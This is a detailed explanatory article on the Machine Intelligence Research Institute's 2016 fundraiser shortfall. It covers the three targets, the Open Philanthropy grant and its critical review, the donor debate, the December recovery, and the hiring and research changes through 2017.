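# MIRI's 2016 fundraiser shortfall and its post-fundraiser update

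## What was MIRI's 2016 fundraiser meant to pay for?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which in 2016 did mathematical research on how to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. Most of its money came from individual donors. From 16 September to 31 October 2016 it ran a public fundraiser with a lowest target of $750,000, and it planned to spend the money mostly on hiring researchers. Eleven days after the fundraiser closed, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, reported in its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) that donors had given $589,316. Year-end gifts made up the difference by 22 December.

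MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for several years its staff mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of AI. According to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker (then the Open Philanthropy Project, now Coefficient Giving), it took its present name and turned to technical research only in 2013. Its research staff then grew quickly. In the summer of 2015 it had three researchers and expected two more within weeks (MIRI, 2015). When the 2016 fundraiser opened, it employed six research fellows and one assistant research fellow, and two more researchers had agreed to join (MIRI, 2016). That count leaves out Soares, whose work was mainly administrative, and Katja Grace, who ran a separately funded forecasting project.

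Spending had also risen, from $950,000 in 2014 to $1.65 million in 2015. It nearly levelled off in 2016, when MIRI expected to spend about $1.75 million. That was slightly less than the $1.825 million it had projected, because it had taken on fewer new researchers than planned. For 2017 it estimated a budget of $2 million to $2.2 million, an increase of 14 to 26 per cent that the fundraiser was meant to make safe.

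### The two research agendas

The researchers divided their time about equally between two programmes. The older one, which MIRI called "agent foundations", concerns how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions, including when the reasoner is part of the world it reasons about. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) defends starting with theory by an analogy with chess: nobody can search the full tree of possible games, but without the idea of such a tree it would be hard to justify trusting any practical chess program.

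The newer programme, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", began in May 2016 under the researcher Jessica Taylor. It started from the possibility that techniques like those of present-day machine learning would lead to human-level general AI (MIRI, 2016). One of its eight problems is how to give a system a hundred burritos as examples and have it make more, without it producing absurdly small ones that are cheap to make and still count as burritos.

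The two programmes differed in what they assumed about advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) presents the machine-learning agenda as the more useful one if advanced AI arrives fairly soon and descends fairly directly from current methods, while agent foundations is not based on any view of when or how it will arrive. In October, MIRI (2016) took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by evidence and argument. Taylor wrote there that her team had imagined, when drawing up the machine-learning agenda, that the technology for human-level AI would exist in about 20 years.

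In the same session, MIRI's chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, said the next hires would be research fellows and assistant research fellows for both programmes. The two people who had already signed on, Abram Demski and Mihály Bárász, would work mostly on agent foundations, so Bourgon hoped the next couple of hires after them would work on machine learning. He did not expect to need many more operations staff, even if the research team doubled in size. Extra donations in the autumn of 2016 would therefore have gone mainly towards researchers' salaries.

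### Runway and the three targets

Because salaries are a commitment that lasts for years and donations can stop at any time, MIRI planned around its runway, the length of time its reserves would last at the planned rate of spending. MIRI said it entered the fundraiser with about 14 months of runway. At its budget of $2–2.2 million a year, or about $167,000–183,000 a month, that implies reserves of roughly $2.3–2.6 million. Open Philanthropy, which had looked at the accounts while deciding on a grant, recorded $2.4–2.6 million. This supports the estimate but doesn't confirm it exactly, because the two figures date from different months and MIRI did not say whether its 14 months included the grant.

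MIRI was in no danger of closing, but it wanted enough money from donors to hire without letting its runway fall much below a year. It set three targets according to how much risk each would let it take. MIRI had started setting multiple targets a year earlier, when *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) described what it would do at several levels of funding. By doing this instead of naming a single sum, MIRI let donors decide how fast it should grow.

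At the basic target of $750,000, MIRI felt good about its ability to carry out its growth plans, though somewhat more cautiously than at the higher targets. At the growth target of $1,000,000, it could take more risks in hiring, with some chance that its runway would fall below a year in 2017 if more people joined than expected. At the stretch target of $1,250,000, such a shortfall would be very unlikely, even if MIRI grew faster than Soares expected. At either of the two higher targets, MIRI could also more confidently pursue some additional programmes, including contracts for outside researchers, more academic outreach, and more training and trials of possible recruits. Donations beyond $1,250,000 would not much change its plans for 2017.

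These descriptions are rather vague, but MIRI's own numbers make them more definite. MIRI assumed that four fifths of its donations over the year would come from the fundraiser. It also expected a final $80,000 payment from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and thought Open Philanthropy would probably renew its $500,000 grant. The results below assume that MIRI began with $2.45 million (14 months at the middle of its budget range), received all of this income within a year and spent $2.1 million.

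| Target | Months of 2017 spending it would cover | Total donations it implies for the year | Runway in September 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, $750,000 | 4.3 | $940,000 | about 10.7 months |
| Growth, $1,000,000 | 5.7 | $1.25 million | about 12.5 months |
| Stretch, $1,250,000 | 7.1 | $1.56 million | about 14.2 months |

The calculation is not MIRI's, but it fits what MIRI wrote about each level. MIRI would end the year with as much runway as it had at the start only if it reached the stretch target. At the basic target, it would spend nearly $600,000 of its reserves, and hiring beyond the plan would shorten the runway further. Every figure in the last column also depends on the renewal and would be almost three months lower without it.

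In the long term, MIRI wanted to grow to between 13 and 17 technical research staff, on a budget of $3–4 million a year, and to hold two years' runway at that size before it left what it called growth mode. That would take $6–8 million in reserve, about three times what it had. Open Philanthropy recorded the same plan in more detail: nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. Soares told Open Philanthropy that once MIRI reached that point, he would stop spending additional time on fundraising. Any further money would go into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety, for which MIRI would have liked $5 million.

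### One fundraiser in place of two

In earlier years, MIRI had run one fundraiser in the summer and another in the winter. In an August 2016 strategy update, MIRI (2016) announced that it would merge them into a single, more ambitious fundraiser in September. Soares explained in MIRI's November update that the purpose was to spend less of the year raising money. Staff had spent large parts of the first half of 2016 writing up results and proposals and coordinating with other researchers, and Soares was looking forward to a few months of uninterrupted research at the end of the year, when a winter fundraiser would have taken place. He imagined keeping to one fundraiser a year afterwards, possibly always in September.

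Because many people decide on their gifts in December, MIRI asked December donors either to pledge early or to give outside the fundraiser. It counted pledges for later in the year and matching gifts from employers towards the total.

The targets relied on a guess that the fundraiser would bring in four fifths of the year's donations. MIRI described this as a projection from current trends, but in 2015 it had received $960,000 during two fundraisers and $467,000 in other donations, so the fundraisers accounted for about two thirds of the total. MIRI now expected a larger share from a single campaign, which would end two months before the usual season for giving. At the 2015 share, the $940,000 in yearly donations implied by the basic target would have required only about $630,000 from the fundraiser. MIRI acknowledged that 2015 had been a somewhat different situation and that it was uncertain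 how much would arrive between November and the following September.

In an October appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, during the fundraiser, MIRI (2016) called its goals ambitious and said it was likely, but not certain, to reach the basic target. Some regular donors were giving less than usual, and new donors would have to make up the difference.

### Open Philanthropy's grant

On 6 September, ten days before the fundraiser opened, MIRI (2016) announced a one-year grant of $500,000 from Open Philanthropy. It was the largest grant MIRI had ever received and its second-largest single contribution of any kind, but it came with a long, mostly unfavourable public assessment of MIRI's research. In August, MIRI had also announced a $300,000 gift from Blake Borgeson, an entrepreneur and computational biologist.

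Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's work especially hard to judge. It asked MIRI for five of its best papers or results from the previous 18 months, with a preference for work by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether one more recruit would be likely to contribute anything valuable. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up four of the papers so that two advisers read each one. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as outside reviewers. MIRI presented the fifth result, which was still unpublished, in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its bearing on safety, and a day-long meeting followed.

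Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations". It judged that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research it might support. Reviewers generally found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy likened the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

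The one clear exception was a paper on making a theorem-proving program reason about proofs in its own logic. The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) estimates that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. An internal adviser also thought the paper was impressive but doubted that it mattered for safety, reasoning that future AI systems would probably use rules of thumb rather than prove theorems.

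Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that would not work, it probably will not work well either. He thought the deeper disagreement was over how hard it would be to make a smarter-than-human system safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning. Before the reviews came in, he estimated a 20 per cent chance that the outside reviewers would rate one of the papers on logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet been able to check) as good, and an 8 per cent chance for another. He thought the two papers mattered mainly because together they had led to the unpublished fifth result, "logical induction", a method for assigning such probabilities.

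The predictions make it harder to see the reviews as a surprise that should have changed MIRI's mind. They were less useful to donors, because if good and bad work on this agenda would both have drawn lukewarm reviews, an outsider had little to go on except trust in MIRI's judgement. The review also barely covered the machine-learning agenda, which was half of the research programme, because that agenda was too new to have produced much work.

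Open Philanthropy gave the money anyway, only partly because of the research it had read. It was unsure of its verdict because so few people were qualified to judge the work, and it noticed that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It expected that supporting MIRI would bring more people, and a wider variety of them, into AI safety, and it hoped for better results from the machine-learning agenda. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early role in setting out the problem of giving AI systems the right values, and the unusual amount of staff time the review had taken.

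Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but decided against it. That would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers, on a staff of seven. Open Philanthropy thought a case could be made for any sum between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 as the figure that would most accurately signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI, but not enough to justify meeting the whole need. It said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant in 2017, and it did renew, on a much larger scale.

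This left other donors to fund most of the expansion. MIRI hoped that the grant and Borgeson's gift would help it double the research team again, but said these plans assumed that everyone else would give about as much as they had in 2015. Excluding grants, donations that year came to about $1.43 million, well above the total implied by the basic target and between the totals implied by the growth and stretch targets.

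## How far short did the fundraiser fall, and why?

The fundraiser closed $160,684, or 21 per cent, below its basic target. In the November update, MIRI counted 247 donors. Its later totals differ from the November one by less than $7,000. A note that MIRI added to the fundraiser announcement on 22 December gives $589,248 from 251 donors, and MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) gives $595,947. In the review, Malo Bourgon mentions that staff often make small corrections to the contributions data.

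This was a good result compared with MIRI's earlier fundraisers. Only the summer 2015 fundraiser had raised more, with $631,957 from 263 donors (Soares 2015). The average gift was almost the same, $2,403 in 2015 and $2,386 in 2016, so most of the difference is because 16 fewer people donated in 2016.

This fundraiser replaced the two that MIRI had held in 2015, and it raised nearly two fifths less than the roughly $960,000 those two raised together. The totals MIRI announced at the time add up to slightly more, about $983,000, of which $351,298 came in December, according to MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016). The basic target was also 19 per cent higher than the most MIRI had ever raised in a single fundraiser.

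Soares reported that MIRI's income for 2016 had reached $1.23 million by 11 November, or $1.73 million with the Open Philanthropy grant. Even the larger sum was slightly less than MIRI expected to spend that year.

### The pace of giving

Most of the money came late. The earliest available figure is in an email that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and one of its research fellows, sent on 19 October to the financier Jeffrey Epstein, by then a convicted sex offender. In the email, *What MIRI does, and why*, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that MIRI had $257,000 with 12 days remaining. A copy is among the files on Epstein that the US Justice Department released. Yudkowsky later recalled, partly from colleagues' accounts, that Epstein offered MIRI money and MIRI decided not to take it. With four days left, Soares wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that about $384,000 had come in.

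| Period | Raised | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September to 19 October | $257,000 | $7,600 |
| 20 to 27 October | about $127,000 | $15,900 |
| 28 to 31 October | about $205,000 | $51,300 |

More than a third of the total arrived in the last four days. Donations often rise near a deadline, so the slow start was weaker evidence of trouble than it must have seemed in October. MIRI reported that the largest gift to its 2017 fundraiser also came towards the very end.

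It did affect the explanations, though, because people proposed several of them before the rush. When Soares gave the $384,000 figure, he estimated it was perhaps 35 to 60 per cent of what he would have expected from past fundraisers. MIRI's income for the year, excluding the Open Philanthropy grant, stood at about $1.02 million, compared with the $1.6 to 2 million it had planned on.

### Why donors might have held back

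In the November update, Soares's best guess was that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year to decide whether to give, and how much. The fundraiser had resembled MIRI's recent summer drives, as would be expected if the winter donors had not yet given, and a preliminary look at the donor database "weakly suggests" that many of them were holding off. The other possibility was a significant decline in support. Soares did not claim to know yet which explanation was right, but if donors made up the shortfall in November and December, MIRI would take this to mean that their support was fairly steady from year to year.

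There was some evidence of a decline. MIRI had said in October that a few regular donors were giving less than usual. Peter (2016), in *The AI Safety Landscape*, a post on an investor's blog, thought that donations from MIRI's usual sources had stagnated when they should have risen, since worry about AI had become respectable and MIRI seemed increasingly competent. He thought hostility had once helped MIRI raise money, because supporters could take its side against the mainstream researchers who dismissed its concerns, but the two sides were no longer clearly divided. A lot of money was also going to other organisations that planned to work on AI safety. Peter disliked the idea that a charity might raise more by provoking conflict, and partly for that reason he made a modest donation, his first to MIRI since 2009.

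Others suspected that the Open Philanthropy grant had discouraged donors. A donor who expects a large funder to fill any remaining gap has little reason to give, because the gift would mostly save the large funder money. On 20 October, after asking Soares what MIRI knew about the slow start, Yudkowsky wrote that autumn might have been a worse time to raise money than they had thought. He also worried that donors had heard about the $500,000 and concluded that MIRI needed less from them. Soares raised the same worry in public a week later. He added that donors might have taken something Open Philanthropy did as a signal that it wanted like-minded people to scale back their support. Either belief would have been mistaken, because Open Philanthropy had deliberately left most of MIRI's need to others.

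The grant also came with a critical review, which could have put donors off regardless of what they thought about MIRI's finances. Gregory Lewis, a frequent contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, made this argument in a long exchange beneath MIRI's October appeal.

### Lewis and Soares

Lewis had complained about MIRI's lack of tangible accomplishments four and a half years earlier, and he thought MIRI's staff were making the review sound milder than it was. The reviewers' doubts about the agenda troubled him less, because trying many approaches seemed sensible in such an obscure field. He was more bothered that they found the work itself unimpressive. He could hardly imagine a fairer review, because two of the people involved, Dewey and Christiano, had worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had studied the research at length. Lewis thought some of the remarks were harsh, including the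 comparison with an unsupervised graduate student, and he was encouraged by MIRI's recent conference papers. But he did not think MIRI's record could easily justify spending $2 million a year, let alone a fundraiser for over a million more.

Soares conceded that the two papers on logical uncertainty were technically easy and that one of the proofs had taken less than a week. In his view, the achievement was working out what to prove, which reviewers find harder to judge afterwards. He also admitted that he had handled Dewey's questions poorly until late in the review, and said he was surprised by how far Dewey's view was from MIRI's. He thought much of the disagreement came from background that MIRI had not yet written down.

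Lewis grew more worried. He replied that if even Dewey could not follow the case for the research, MIRI began to look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He thought a better explanation was that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not doing much good research.

Lewis was more tentative about the money. He thought donors might be trying to give last, each hoping that somebody else would fill the gap, but judging this would require knowing how donations were usually timed relative to a deadline. If support really was shrinking, he suspected the review was the cause. Donors might have read support that came with such criticism as an argument against further growth, and cut their gifts until MIRI's total income was back at the level of previous years. Or they might have become less enthusiastic after a mixed verdict from a respected funder, and given some of their money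 elsewhere.

Soares called Lewis's scepticism reasonable and did not dispute that the review could have this effect. He wrote that a cautious donor was right to wait for clearer results, and that a bolder donor without great confidence in MIRI's mathematical intuitions might well stop giving after learning that Dewey disagreed with them. He suspected that other people had reacted the same way as Lewis but had not said so.

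Lewis backed his view with an even-odds bet of $1,000 against the researcher Carl Shulman on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would judge MIRI's research more favourably. The loser would pay a charity of the winner's choice. Shulman won within about a year, when Open Philanthropy renewed and enlarged its grant in October 2017. It did so largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had sent it a very positive review of logical induction, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Lewis conceded on the forum that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed, and at Shulman's request the $1,000 went to MIRI. Lewis lost a second, similar bet after four months, though the winner had expected to wait up to two years for the result, according to the winner's *Bet Payoff 1*.

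Lewis lost the bets about how Open Philanthropy's opinion would change, although its advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research. The result doesn't show whether his guess about donors was right, because only the first review was available to them in October 2016.

### The December recovery

Donors had covered only about half of the gap by 13 December, according to MIRI's *December 2016 Newsletter* (2016), but they covered the rest in the next nine days. In its January newsletter, MIRI put the total for its informal November and December push at about $450,000, nearly three times the gap, so about $370,000 must have come after 13 December. MIRI later estimated that it raised about $430,000 in December alone, more than in December 2014 or December 2015, when it was running winter fundraisers.

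MIRI reported income of $2,285,200 for all of 2016, up from $1,584,109 in 2015. The 2016 figure includes the Open Philanthropy grant, which Bourgon lists among the main causes of the increase. Excluding the grant, MIRI received about $1.79 million, close to the middle of the $1.6–2 million it had planned on. About $555,000 of the year's income arrived after 11 November, about $105,000 more than the push brought in. MIRI did not explain the difference. Part of it may be grants, or pledges that MIRI had counted in the fundraiser and donors paid later.

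This outcome fits Soares's explanation well. In 2015 MIRI raised $632,000 in the summer and $351,000 in December. In 2016 it raised $589,000 in the autumn and about $430,000 in December. Donors behaved much as if MIRI had held its usual two fundraisers and started the first one late. MIRI had assumed the fundraiser would bring in four fifths of a year's donations, but the end-of-year push alone cut that share to 57 per cent at most, with eight months still to go before the next September. Together they raised about $1.04 million, more than the $940,000 that the basic target implied for the full year. MIRI had set a reachable target for the year's giving but was wrong about when the money would come. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) acknowledges that the experiment also failed to save staff time as intended, because staff had to go on raising money until the end of December.

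Bourgon's analysis of the donors supports the same conclusion. He divided the year into four periods and found similar ratios in each after excluding the Open Philanthropy grant. He took this as a sign that some of MIRI's existing donors had chosen to wait, and that there had been no last-minute surge of new funders. MIRI retained 89 per cent of its 2015 funders' support in dollars, compared with an average of 46 per cent for American charities. It retained an ordinary 45 per cent of the funders themselves, so those who left must mostly have been small donors. The total number of funders still rose from 491 to 571.

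These figures are hard to reconcile with complete crowding out. Lewis had imagined donors cutting back until MIRI's total income returned to its earlier level. That looked quite plausible on 11 November, when MIRI had received $1.73 million for the year, including the grant, compared with $1.58 million in all of 2015. But by the end of the year, total income was $700,000 higher than in 2015, and income from everyone except Open Philanthropy was $200,000 higher.

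A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Blake Borgeson's $300,000 gift was larger than that entire $200,000 increase. Excluding his gift and all grants, donors gave about $1.40 million in 2016 and $1.43 million in 2015. This comparison is a little unfair because it removes a very large gift from only one year, but it agrees with Peter's impression that the usual sources had stagnated. Bourgon reported that small, mid-sized, large and very large funders all gave more than in 2015, and the two findings are compatible if a few of the biggest regular donors cut back. The projection of $1.6–2 million is too wide to settle whether there was a smaller effect. If donors would otherwise have given $1.9 million, the grant and the review together cost MIRI about $100,000, and the yearly total would not show it.

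### What the recovery cannot settle

The December recovery is weaker evidence against crowding out than it first appears, because the money did not necessarily come from donors who had been holding back since October. MIRI had told everyone that it was short. In MIRI's *November 2016 Newsletter* (2016), staff asked readers to spread the word, since without an official winter fundraiser they would rely more on word of mouth to reach new donors. Anyone who had skipped the fundraiser because they believed Open Philanthropy was paying for everything could now see that it was not. If those donors returned in December, they would look exactly like donors who always give in December.

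Four people also recommended MIRI publicly that month. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford (FHI), explained why he was giving to MIRI for the first time. He thought Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI's progress was quite unfair. He was also giving partly because MIRI had missed its target, so extra money would probably affect how much work got done in the coming year. *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity* (2016), by the investment analyst Ben Hoskin, compared the 2016 output of the main AI-risk organisations with their budgets. Hoskin called the logical induction paper very impressive and decided to split most of his donation between MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more for MIRI. Lewis was one of the people who helped him review the draft.

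The other two recommendations came from Open Philanthropy staff, in a list of suggestions for individual donors published in December. Dewey included MIRI despite his reservations about its research. He asked donors to make up their own minds and advised them not to treat Open Philanthropy's funding as "decisive evidence". Nick Beckstead, who had also worked on the grant, made MIRI his first choice for reducing risks from AI, ahead of FHI, because he saw a larger funding gap at MIRI. Advice like this would have reassured a donor who had taken the review or the size of the grant as a reason not to give.

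The timing suggests that the public posts may have helped close the gap. MIRI's newsletter of 13 December, when the gap was half closed, pointed readers only to Cotton-Barratt and Hoskin. By 22 December, when the gap was fully closed, MIRI was also citing Dewey and Beckstead. But year-end donors tend to give in those same weeks, and Bourgon said only that the posts had "possibly" motivated some donors.

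Donations in December 2015 give a rough idea of how much the recommendations could have mattered. If donors had given the same amount in December 2016, MIRI would have received about $350,000, more than twice what it needed to close the gap. They actually gave $80,000 more, which could be gifts postponed from the autumn or new money that the appeal and the recommendations attracted. The $350,000 is an imperfect baseline, because MIRI ran an official fundraiser in December 2015 but only an informal one a year later.

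## What did the shortfall change in MIRI's budget, hiring and research?

In the November update, written before December donors closed the gap, Soares made MIRI's hiring plans depend on whether donors made up the missing $160,000 by the end of the year. If they did, MIRI would see it as a sign of steady support and could quickly use extra donations to hire researchers. If they did not, it would prepare for more surprises by building a longer runway before hiring many more people.

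The shortfall was small, slightly less than one month of MIRI's budgeted spending for 2017. It mattered more as evidence of how reliable donors were. An organisation that pays salaries from donations needs larger reserves if those donations are unpredictable, even when the average is the same. Soares wrote that the main purpose of a fundraiser was to secure a stable, long-term flow of money for researchers' salaries. Individual donors could come and go as long as donors as a group were reliable.

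MIRI already had several candidates it wanted to take on for a researcher trial, a paid period of about three months, but could not afford trials for all of them. Soares estimated that each additional $75,000 a year in expected funding would probably lead to one more trial over the next 18 months, up to a limit of three to five.

Spread over 18 months, the $160,000 gap comes to about $107,000 a year, or 1.4 trials at Soares's rate of $75,000 a year per trial. Dividing $160,000 directly by $75,000 gives about two trials, which would treat a single sum as yearly income that MIRI could count on. Even 1.4 is probably too many, because a successful trial leads to a job, and the salary continues after the single sum has run out. But if closing the gap persuaded MIRI that donors would give more every year, it could justify more than two trials. Soares did not show how he arrived at the $75,000.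 Over 18 months it comes to $112,500, which seems a lot for three months of one candidate's time, so he may have allowed for the cost of hiring some of those who did well.

He also expected that closing the gap would let senior staff spend less time raising money and let MIRI attempt more ambitious outreach and recruitment. He announced no change to the research agenda and did not suggest that researchers would work on different problems if MIRI didn't raise the money. The plans that depended on donations concerned how fast MIRI would grow and how its staff would spend their time.

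When donors closed the gap, Soares added a note to the post. He wrote that MIRI still lacked the money to try out as many researchers as it wanted, but that 2016 would not be an unusually bad year and MIRI could "seriously consider (though not take for granted)" growing faster over the next couple of years. He added that donations in December and January would still substantially affect hiring in 2017 and 2018.

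### The budget and the first hires

In its next fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) reported spending $1.73 million in 2016, compared with a predicted $1.83 million. The fundraiser can explain very little of this difference, because MIRI already expected all but about $20,000 of it when the fundraiser opened. Over the whole of 2016, MIRI received about $550,000 more than it spent.

In April 2017, MIRI budgeted $2.1–2.5 million for the year, most likely $2.25 million. It had estimated $2–2.2 million the previous September, so its planned spending rose after it missed its fundraising target. Some of the increase was for overhead. MIRI's annual revenue had passed $2 million, which brought extra accounting costs, and it had started outsourcing some of its bookkeeping.

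MIRI had also begun to hire. On 31 March, MIRI (2017) announced two new research fellows, Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff, both from Google. Eisenstat had worked on building deep learning models automatically at Google, but his research at MIRI was about the foundations of reasoning and agency. He had already worked with MIRI on decision theory. In April, MIRI said it had other potential research hires. It was also looking for software engineers who could quickly build and test safety ideas related to machine learning, and wanted interns to try out for those jobs.

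This is roughly what Soares had said would happen if donors closed the gap, except that the events budget shrank. MIRI planned more internal retreats and fewer events like its 2015 summer workshops and its 2016 colloquium series, although Soares had linked closing the gap to more ambitious outreach. MIRI had a reason other than the shortfall for doing less broad outreach. It had begun to move away from addressing AI researchers in general after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of practical research problems, came out in 2016. It now preferred to work closely with people it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind.

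MIRI connected one possible change of plan with the missed target. It thought there was a good chance it would go back to two fundraisers a year, so that it could carry out its growth plans with more confidence.

### Why the research changed

MIRI's research changed much more than its budget did. In the April post, MIRI said its senior staff now expected human-level AI sooner than before. They cited the money and excitement in the field, the number of leading groups that openly aimed at general AI, and clearer signs that such groups could be profitable. They were also impressed that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had beaten the best human players using techniques that were already known. MIRI's researchers did not agree on a date. On average, they thought human-level AI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had thought a year or two earlier, but collectively they still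 saw a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built it by then.

MIRI concluded from this that its relations with the existing leading groups mattered more, because fewer important new groups would have time to appear. It also gave more weight to scenarios in which advanced AI shared features with present-day machine learning. It planned to explore some new safety ideas without publishing the work, at least until late 2017. It was unsure whether this research would also help people build more capable AI. If it did, publishing it could leave less time to make such systems safe. Keeping the work private also meant that researchers wouldn't have to weigh that risk for every result or spend time writing up their work.

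Soares therefore expected fewer new public results in 2017. Each year MIRI scored its progress in five areas from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and in March he had recorded his predictions for 2017.

| Research area | Predicted for 2016 | MIRI's score for 2016 | Predicted for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning by a reasoner that is part of its world | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
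| How a system can trust a successor that reasons better than it does | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Giving a system the right values | 3 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI placed most of its work on the machine-learning agenda in the last two areas, the only ones where results in 2016 fell short of the prediction. These scores are MIRI's own and rather rough, but they suggest that the newer agenda was struggling because of the research itself.

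The agenda then lost its researchers. MIRI had initially expected Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its research team, to spend most of their time on the agenda for at least a year. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and LaVictoire had left. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on a public wiki, Critch had taken leave and MIRI expected to do relatively little work on the agenda over the following year.

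This is a little surprising, because MIRI had presented the machine-learning agenda as the more useful of the two if advanced AI came soon and grew out of current methods, and its staff had now come to think both were more likely. In its review of 2017, published late the following year, MIRI (2018) still called the agenda's problems highly important but said they had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research. Taylor had spent much of the time on other things, including logical induction. Taylor also came to think that the team had chosen problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, but had lacked the strong intuition that solutions existed, which had guided the work on agent foundations.

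In its July newsletter, MIRI named four new full-time researchers: Eisenstat, Herreshoff, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the logical induction paper. MIRI attributed a shift in its research priorities to these arrivals and to the two departures. Demski and Mihály Bárász, who is not among the four, had agreed to join before anyone knew of the shortfall. Bourgon had hoped to hire machine-learning researchers next, but at least one of the four, Eisenstat, worked mainly on foundations.

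MIRI did not attribute any of these research changes to the shortfall, and the dates make a connection unlikely. Donors had closed the gap more than three months before the April post and about half a year before MIRI announced the departures. There is no sign that anyone began looking for another job in November because the funding seemed insecure, though it is possible. MIRI described the researchers on the machine-learning agenda as leaving on good terms.

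### The money that arrived in 2017

Any caution that remained after December had little time to affect hiring. On 30 May 2017, MIRI received a surprise gift of $1.01 million from an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, its largest donation up to then, according to MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017). The gift came outside any fundraiser and was more than six times the gap that had worried Soares in November. The donor, who remained anonymous, later gave cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for about $15.6 million, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021).

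In October 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a grant of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year in 2016 but decided against it, partly because it had made few grants in AI safety and feared that a large one would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. By 2017 it had made several more AI safety grants, so this was less of a concern.

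The other reason was the favourable review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with a similar reputation in machine learning and interest in AI safety who was as enthusiastic as the reviewer about MIRI's technical work. It would not normally make such a grant because of one review, but it already valued MIRI's thoughtfulness and distinctive approach. It was still sceptical, but now found much more convincing the more modest claim that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Open Philanthropy did not give MIRI's missed fundraising target as a reason.

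Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's annual budget. This did much to solve the problem Soares had described in November, because a three-year commitment is a much safer basis for salaries than the hope that donors will give as much next year as they did this year. The first payment covered about 60 per cent of what MIRI spent in 2017. With the cryptocurrency gifts, including those to its December fundraiser, MIRI raised $5,849,500 that year, nearly three times its spending.

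### Staff turnover and the 2017 accounts

MIRI spent less in 2017 than it had planned in April, even though it had far more money than it expected. In December it estimated that it would spend roughly $1.9 million for the year. MIRI explained that personnel costs were its largest expense, and that unusually high turnover among research staff had left it with fewer net additions than it had budgeted for. By July, four researchers had joined, but two had left and a third was on leave, so the number at work had risen by only one.

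The later annual review gives a total of just below $2.1 million and describes MIRI's projections as "fairly accurate". That total is nearly $200,000 higher than the December figure, or more than a month of spending, and MIRI did not explain the difference. The December figure was an estimate made before the year had ended, so the review is the better source.

| When MIRI gave the figure | 2017 spending |
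|---|---|
| September 2016, budget | $2–2.2 million |
| April 2017, budget | $2.1–2.5 million |
| December 2017, estimate | about $1.9 million |
| Annual review, actual spending | just below $2.1 million |

The final spending total was almost exactly in the middle of the range budgeted in September 2016, which the fundraiser was meant to support, but about 7 per cent below the $2.25 million that MIRI thought most likely in April. In both the review and the December appeal, MIRI attributes the largest deviation from its budget to the departure of the researchers on the machine-learning agenda. By then, a lack of donations was not limiting spending.

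It is harder to tell whether the shortfall led MIRI to run fewer researcher trials early in the year. The annual review mentions trials only for software engineers, who spent the summer training for research jobs, and MIRI hired one of them. Soares had said in December that money still limited the number of researchers MIRI could try, so MIRI may have put off a trial or two before the May gift arrived. That would have been a small, temporary setback.

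By the end of 2017, MIRI wanted to grow faster than it had planned before the shortfall. A year earlier it had meant to grow slowly to 13–17 research staff and then stop, but now it expected to reach that size much sooner and go beyond it. It hoped to add about ten research staff over the next two years, mostly engineers, and to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. It had already hired its first two engineers for the new work, Jesse Liptrap, who had spent four years at Google, and Nick Tarleton, a former lead architect at a search startup.

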